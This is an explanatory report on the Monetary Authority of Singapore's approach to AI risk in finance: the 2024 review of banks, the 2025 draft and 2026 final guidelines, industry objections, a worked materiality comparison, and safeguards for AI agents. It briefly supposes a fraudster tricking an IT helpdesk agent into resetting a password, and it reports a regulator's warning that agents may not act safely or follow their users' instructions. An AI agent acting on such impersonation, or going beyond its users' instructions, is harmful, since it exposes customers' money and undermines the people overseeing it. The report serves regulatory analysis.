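The paper is most useful on testing. The more advanced banks tested generative AI at three levels: the model alone, often using public results; the model on the bank's own tasks; and the whole system. A model that summarises well in general may do badly on a bank's complaints, because they are not public and refer to its particular services. The paper therefore describes how a bank can build its own test set from past records, or have experts write good summaries for comparison. Banks were also exploring systems that retrieve internal documents and answer from them, with citations that staff can check.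 MAS warned that such systems can still hallucinate.

MAS presented its findings as good practices rather than failings, but the paper also describes several gaps in what banks were doing. A few banks kept their AI inventory in spreadsheets, which easily go out of date. Most banks required independent validation only for higher-risk AI. Other AI got a peer review, often by another team in the same reporting line. Most banks were still revising their risk frameworks for generative AI. Some suppliers might not tell a bank about a model change they considered unimportant, and banks were trying to fix this through their contracts.

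MAS said that the good practices should generally apply to other financial institutions too, and acknowledged that firms varied greatly in how well they managed AI risk. The review covered only selected banks, so it is poor evidence of whether other firms can follow the practices or what they lack. Large banks had teams for validating models long before generative AI, but a small payment company may have no such team and may not know that a supplier has added AI to software it already uses.

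The paper also does not show how customers fared. It covers policies, inventories and tests, but gives no figures for wrongly refused loans, misleading answers or successful appeals. There was little to observe yet about how generative AI affected customers, because banks were having staff use it rather than letting it deal with customers directly.

### Writing guidance together, or inspecting

Firms volunteered for MindForge and decided which of their experiences to share. In the review, MAS chose the banks and the subject, and could compare the banks' answers. Inspection is therefore more likely to uncover a weakness that a firm would leave out of a case study. Joint writing, unlike inspection alone, produces instructions that the firms have agreed they can follow.

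As with Veritas, the worry about joint writing is that large firms help set the standard by which MAS will later judge them. QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark* reported that Frankie Phua of UOB praised MindForge for bringing the industry together to "co-create" guidelines on AI risk. A participating bank has an interest in a standard it already meets. Such a standard could be too lenient, or so elaborate that smaller competitors struggle to meet it. The technology companies also had an interest, since they sell AI services to banks and the handbook covers how firms should assess suppliers. There is no evidence that any member weakened the text, but the published member lists include no consumer group that might have objected.

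The usual reply is that only the people who use the systems can supply practical detail. The information paper supports this. Banks had learned from experience that they needed a contract clause obliging suppliers to announce changes to a model, which a regulator probably would not have thought of alone. David Tan of Income Insurance told QA Financial that working closely with the regulator lets firms of different sizes apply the guidance proportionately.

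The reply is right about detail, but it does not settle who should decide how strict the standard is, and the same is true of the choice of a fairness measure. MAS can use the firms' methods and still decide how strict the standard should be.

Large banks also influenced the 2024 review, because MAS drew its good practices from what the selected banks were already doing. Most of these banks judged the materiality of AI by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it, and MAS used the same three dimensions in its 2025 draft guidelines. To find out whether that standard suits other firms, MAS would have to examine smaller ones and look at what happened to their customers.

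## The AI risk guidelines, from the 2025 draft to the 2026 text

On 13 November 2025, MAS published draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, proposed for every firm it regulates, in a release that Mondo Visione carried as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). MAS had taken its 2024 good practices from selected banks. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, MAS was responding to firms' wider and more complex use of AI and to growing risks, including hallucination, security weaknesses and breaches of personal data. The consultation ran until 31 January 2026, and MAS issued the final text on 7 October 2026.

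### What the draft asked firms to do

A firm applying the draft first had to work out which of its tools were AI. MAS used the term for a model, a system or a use case, according to Baker McKenzie. A model turns data and assumptions into estimates, decisions or recommendations. A system combines one or more models with other components, and a use case is the job the firm gives it. For example, a chatbot is a system built on a language model, and answering customers' questions about card fees is a use case. Tools that only follow rules written in advance, such as a mortgage calculator, did not count as AI, but a credit-scoring model fitted to past loans presumably did.

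A firm's duties depended on how it used AI. Every firm needed at least a basic policy. A firm that used AI as an integrated part of its business processes also needed an oversight framework, a way to identify AI, an inventory and assessments of risk materiality. The other duties, which covered life cycle controls, staff and infrastructure, applied where relevant, and firms could scale them to the materiality of each use.

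An annex to the draft gave IT helpdesk bots and contract review tools as examples of what was in scope but excluded summarising research papers, according to the response from the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026). ASIFMA, whose roughly 150 members include banks, asset managers and law firms, found the boundary unclear. It also pointed to a footnote that seemed to apply life cycle controls even to firms that needed only a basic policy.

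The board and senior management had to oversee AI risk, foster a suitable risk culture, check that existing risk frameworks covered AI, and make clear who was accountable for what. MAS also proposed that firms with material overall exposure to AI risk have a dedicated committee with members from across the firm. ASIFMA considered the board's duties too detailed. It wanted boards to set strategy and risk appetite, and to leave day-to-day oversight to board committees and managers.

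Next, the firm needed a consistent way to find AI in all its business areas, and it had to be clear who was responsible for doing so. This is difficult because an employee can start using an AI tool, or a supplier can add one to existing software, without telling the risk department. ASIFMA asked whether MAS expected software that detects AI automatically, declarations by staff, or a mix of the two depending on risk.

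The firm then had to record what it found in an accurate, up-to-date inventory. Each entry had to include key details, and the firm had to review periodically whether those details still suited newer kinds of AI.

For each use, the firm also had to assess risk materiality twice, before applying any controls ("inherent" materiality) and after ("residual" materiality). A chatbot that can make payments might have high inherent materiality but lower residual materiality if staff must approve each payment. If the firm recorded only the residual materiality, it could overlook how much the lower rating depended on that approval.

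The life cycle controls covered twelve areas. Some of these follow the order in which a firm builds and uses a system:

- **Before launch:** the firm checks that its data are suitable and representative, chooses an algorithm that fits the purpose, tests the system and documents its development so that others can reproduce and audit it. Independent reviewers then examine the system, and the firm separately reviews its technology and security.
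- **After launch:** the firm monitors the system, controls changes to it and retires it when it is no longer needed or has become too risky. It also periodically reviews the combined risk of all its AI.

The other areas, which applied throughout, were explainability, fairness, human oversight, AI from other companies, and technology and cyber risk. High-risk AI also needed a contingency plan.

Finally, the firm needed enough competent staff and adequate infrastructure. The draft even named types of processor, and ASIFMA suggested that MAS ask only for infrastructure that was "resilient and scalable".

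### Comparing a credit model with a helpdesk agent

The materiality assessment had to cover at least how much harm the AI could do (impact), how complex the technology is (complexity), and how far the firm depends on the AI or lets it act alone (reliance). MAS left each firm to set its own method, and the choice of method can change the result considerably.

Suppose a bank rates two systems from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The first is a simple credit-scoring model that uses income, debts and repayment history to decide most loan applications automatically. The second is an AI agent that helps the bank's staff with IT problems. It can restart programs and install approved software, and staff can call a technician if it fails.

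The credit model gets 3 for impact, because a fault could make it wrongly refuse thousands of people, 3 for reliance and 1 for complexity. The helpdesk agent gets 1 for impact, 2 for reliance and 3 for complexity, because, according to ASIFMA, the draft classed all AI agents as complex. The bank treats an average of 2.5 or more as high materiality and one below 1.75 as low.

| | Credit-scoring model | IT helpdesk agent |
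|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3 | 1 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 |
| Reliance | 3 | 2 |
| Average of all three | 2.3 (medium) | 2.0 (medium) |
| Average of impact and reliance | 3.0 (high) | 1.5 (low) |
| Highest of all three | 3 (high) | 3 (high) |

If the bank averages all three ratings, both systems come out as medium. The credit model's simplicity lowers its rating despite the harm it could do to borrowers, and the agent gets as much scrutiny as a system that decides who can borrow. If the bank leaves out complexity, the credit model is rated high and the agent is rated low. Taking the highest of the three ratings avoids underrating the credit model, but makes every agent high-risk, whatever it does.

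There is still a case for considering complexity, because complex systems can fail in ways that nobody foresaw and the bank may have underestimated the agent's impact. If the agent could also reset passwords, a fraudster posing as an employee might get it to reset the password for an account with access to customers' money. The bank should then raise the impact rating, but it might not have looked for this danger if it had dismissed the agent as a minor internal tool.

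A better method would start with impact and reliance, then let high complexity raise the rating by one level but never let low complexity reduce it. The credit model would stay high, and the agent would move from low to medium. ASIFMA wanted something similar, with complexity as a secondary factor.

### The industry's objections and the final text

According to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, MAS said that respondents had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. The two responses from industry associations show that firms could support this approach and still dislike much of the draft. ASIFMA backed MAS's overall approach but asked for changes to most parts of the draft. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents asset managers worldwide, said that any guidance should be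 proportionate but would have preferred no new guidelines.

The institute argued that rules which apply to any technology already cover AI. Fund managers must give accurate information and keep their systems secure, whether or not they use AI. The institute feared that detailed AI guidelines would discourage firms from adopting useful tools, and wanted MAS to concentrate on joint work such as Project MindForge.

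The 2024 review of banks is some evidence against this, because it found gaps in how banks managed AI even though general risk rules already applied to them. A voluntary handbook could also address such gaps, but firms would have less reason to follow it.

MAS went ahead with the guidelines, and the final text has four key expectations, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms should strengthen oversight with clear accountabilities, manage AI risks across the life cycle, manage the risks from other companies' AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk. These expectations address some of the industry's objections more clearly than others.

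Most ASIFMA members opposed using complexity as a main measure of risk. They argued that it does not reliably predict harm and would become outdated as technology advanced. The Investment Company Institute did not mention complexity but wanted firms to have flexibility in assessing materiality. The final text lets firms take different approaches in proportion to their risk profiles, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). That favours the institute's request, but leaves unclear whether complexity remains one of the required measures.

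ASIFMA said most firms already had committees that could oversee AI risk, and that a separate one would be a burden, particularly for small firms. It also wanted global or regional committees to count. The Investment Company Institute asked that firms be able to use existing bodies and their group's resources. The draft had already allowed foreign firms to use their parent company's framework, according to Sanganeria's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. Under the final text's expectation on oversight, the board and senior management set the risk appetite, frameworks and policies, as Tan reported. An existing committee could help with all of that, but the expectation leaves open whether a firm with high exposure still needs a separate one.

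**The inventory.** ASIFMA warned that a full inventory entry for every use of AI would be an "immense operational burden" and might put firms off adopting AI. It was also unclear whether several agents running on one system needed separate entries. ASIFMA proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and a minimal set of details for the rest. This seems a sensible compromise, because a firm has to find a use before it can judge the risk, and even a short entry can show that fifty minor tools depend on the same outside model. The final text's emphasis on proportionality may allow shorter entries. Firms are less likely to have got extra time, because the draft put the inventory among the risk management systems, which are due first.

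**AI inside suppliers' services.** ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover AI that a firm buys, but not AI that a supplier uses to provide some other service. For example, an insurer might hire a call centre that later starts using AI to summarise customers' calls. The insurer would not have chosen the AI and might be unable to inspect it. In the draft, MAS expected a firm to do its own tests if a supplier disclosed too little, and ASIFMA asked what would count as too little. ASIFMA also wanted suppliers to remain accountable for the parts they control.

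MAS did not give the industry what it wanted on this point. Firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if another company develops, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). It is reasonable to hold the insurer responsible, because its customers did not choose the call centre and cannot negotiate with it. But as under the FEAT principles, a firm can be accountable for AI that it cannot fully inspect. Small firms will find this hardest, since they have little power to demand information from a large technology company.

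A **kill switch** lets a firm shut down an AI system immediately. ASIFMA said kill switches might not be feasible for some system designs, and asked when a firm could use a milder control instead. The firm could slow the system down, disable only part of it, or send its work to a backup. Milder controls are sometimes safer. If a bank switched off its fraud detection with no backup, it would have to stop all payments or let them through unchecked. The four key expectations do not specify when a full kill switch is necessary.

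MAS had proposed a 12-month transition. ASIFMA accepted this on condition that MAS provide checklists and templates, but also suggested phasing in the more difficult parts. The Investment Company Institute wanted MAS to wait until the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for securities regulators, had decided whether it needed to do more on AI.

MAS did not wait, but it did adopt phases. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives the dates for each part:

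| Date | What firms should have in place |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight and risk management systems |
| 7 October 2028 | Life cycle controls and capabilities |

The order makes sense because a firm must know what AI it has and how much each use matters before it can choose controls. But a firm could identify a high-risk system in 2027 and have another year before the guidelines expect it to have full controls. The MindForge toolkit meets at least part of the request for practical help.

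### In what sense the guidelines bind

As with MAS's other guidelines, ignoring these is not an offence, but it can affect how MAS rates and supervises a firm. For example, MAS can ask to see a firm's AI inventory, and a firm without one will find it hard to argue that it has its AI under control.

Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* called the draft less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but said firms "must adopt" its controls and predicted major compliance work. "Must" overstates the guidelines' legal force, though many compliance departments will probably read them as mandatory.

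Some AI failures can also breach MAS's binding notices on technology risk, cyber hygiene and outsourcing, which apply to firms whether or not a system uses AI. If an AI agent brought down a bank's critical payment system, the bank could be in breach of the notice on technology risk, and its neglect of the AI guidelines might help explain the breach. In the draft, MAS also told firms to consider the relevant notices when judging whether their infrastructure was adequate for AI.

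This overlap was one of ASIFMA's main complaints. Firms already judge how material a supplier is under the outsourcing rules, mostly by what would happen if it failed. A second test for AI could produce a different result for the same supplier. ASIFMA therefore wanted MAS to build the AI controls into existing frameworks, to save work and clarify which duties are legally binding.

### AI agents and cyber risk in 2026

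The final guidelines cover AI agents as well as other AI, but MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, Tan reported. ASIFMA had said that the draft still seemed to assume traditional machine learning. It asked for guidance on systems in which several agents work together, because an error by one can grow as others act on it. Even without such growth, if four agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole task goes right only about 81% of the time.

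MAS had already begun work on this with the industry. In July 2026 it announced a framework of safeguards for agents under its BuildFin.ai programme (Lim, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026). Agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task (CNA, *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services*, 2026). Firms often use agents to review documents, write structured assessments and produce more personalised insights for customers. Checks before a task matter more for agents than for earlier systems because a person can ignore a bad summary but may be unable to recover a payment.

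The same month, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce. CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026) described the taskforce's job as preparing defences. The taskforce deals with risks from frontier models, the most capable AI available. These models can threaten even a bank that uses no AI. The AI risk guidelines would do little to protect such a bank, because they concern the AI that firms use.

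In November, MAS's chairman announced three "National AI Missions" for finance: preventing financial crime, financing small and medium-sized businesses, and making transactions by AI agents safe (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). The next day Chia Der Jiun, MAS's managing director, warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts. He said there were not enough safeguards to ensure that agents would act safely and follow their users' instructions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*).

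Chia's warning concerns a case the guidelines may not cover. If a customer gives a password to an agent from a technology company, the bank is not using that agent and has not hired its maker. The bank may not be able to tell that the agent, rather than the customer, has logged in.
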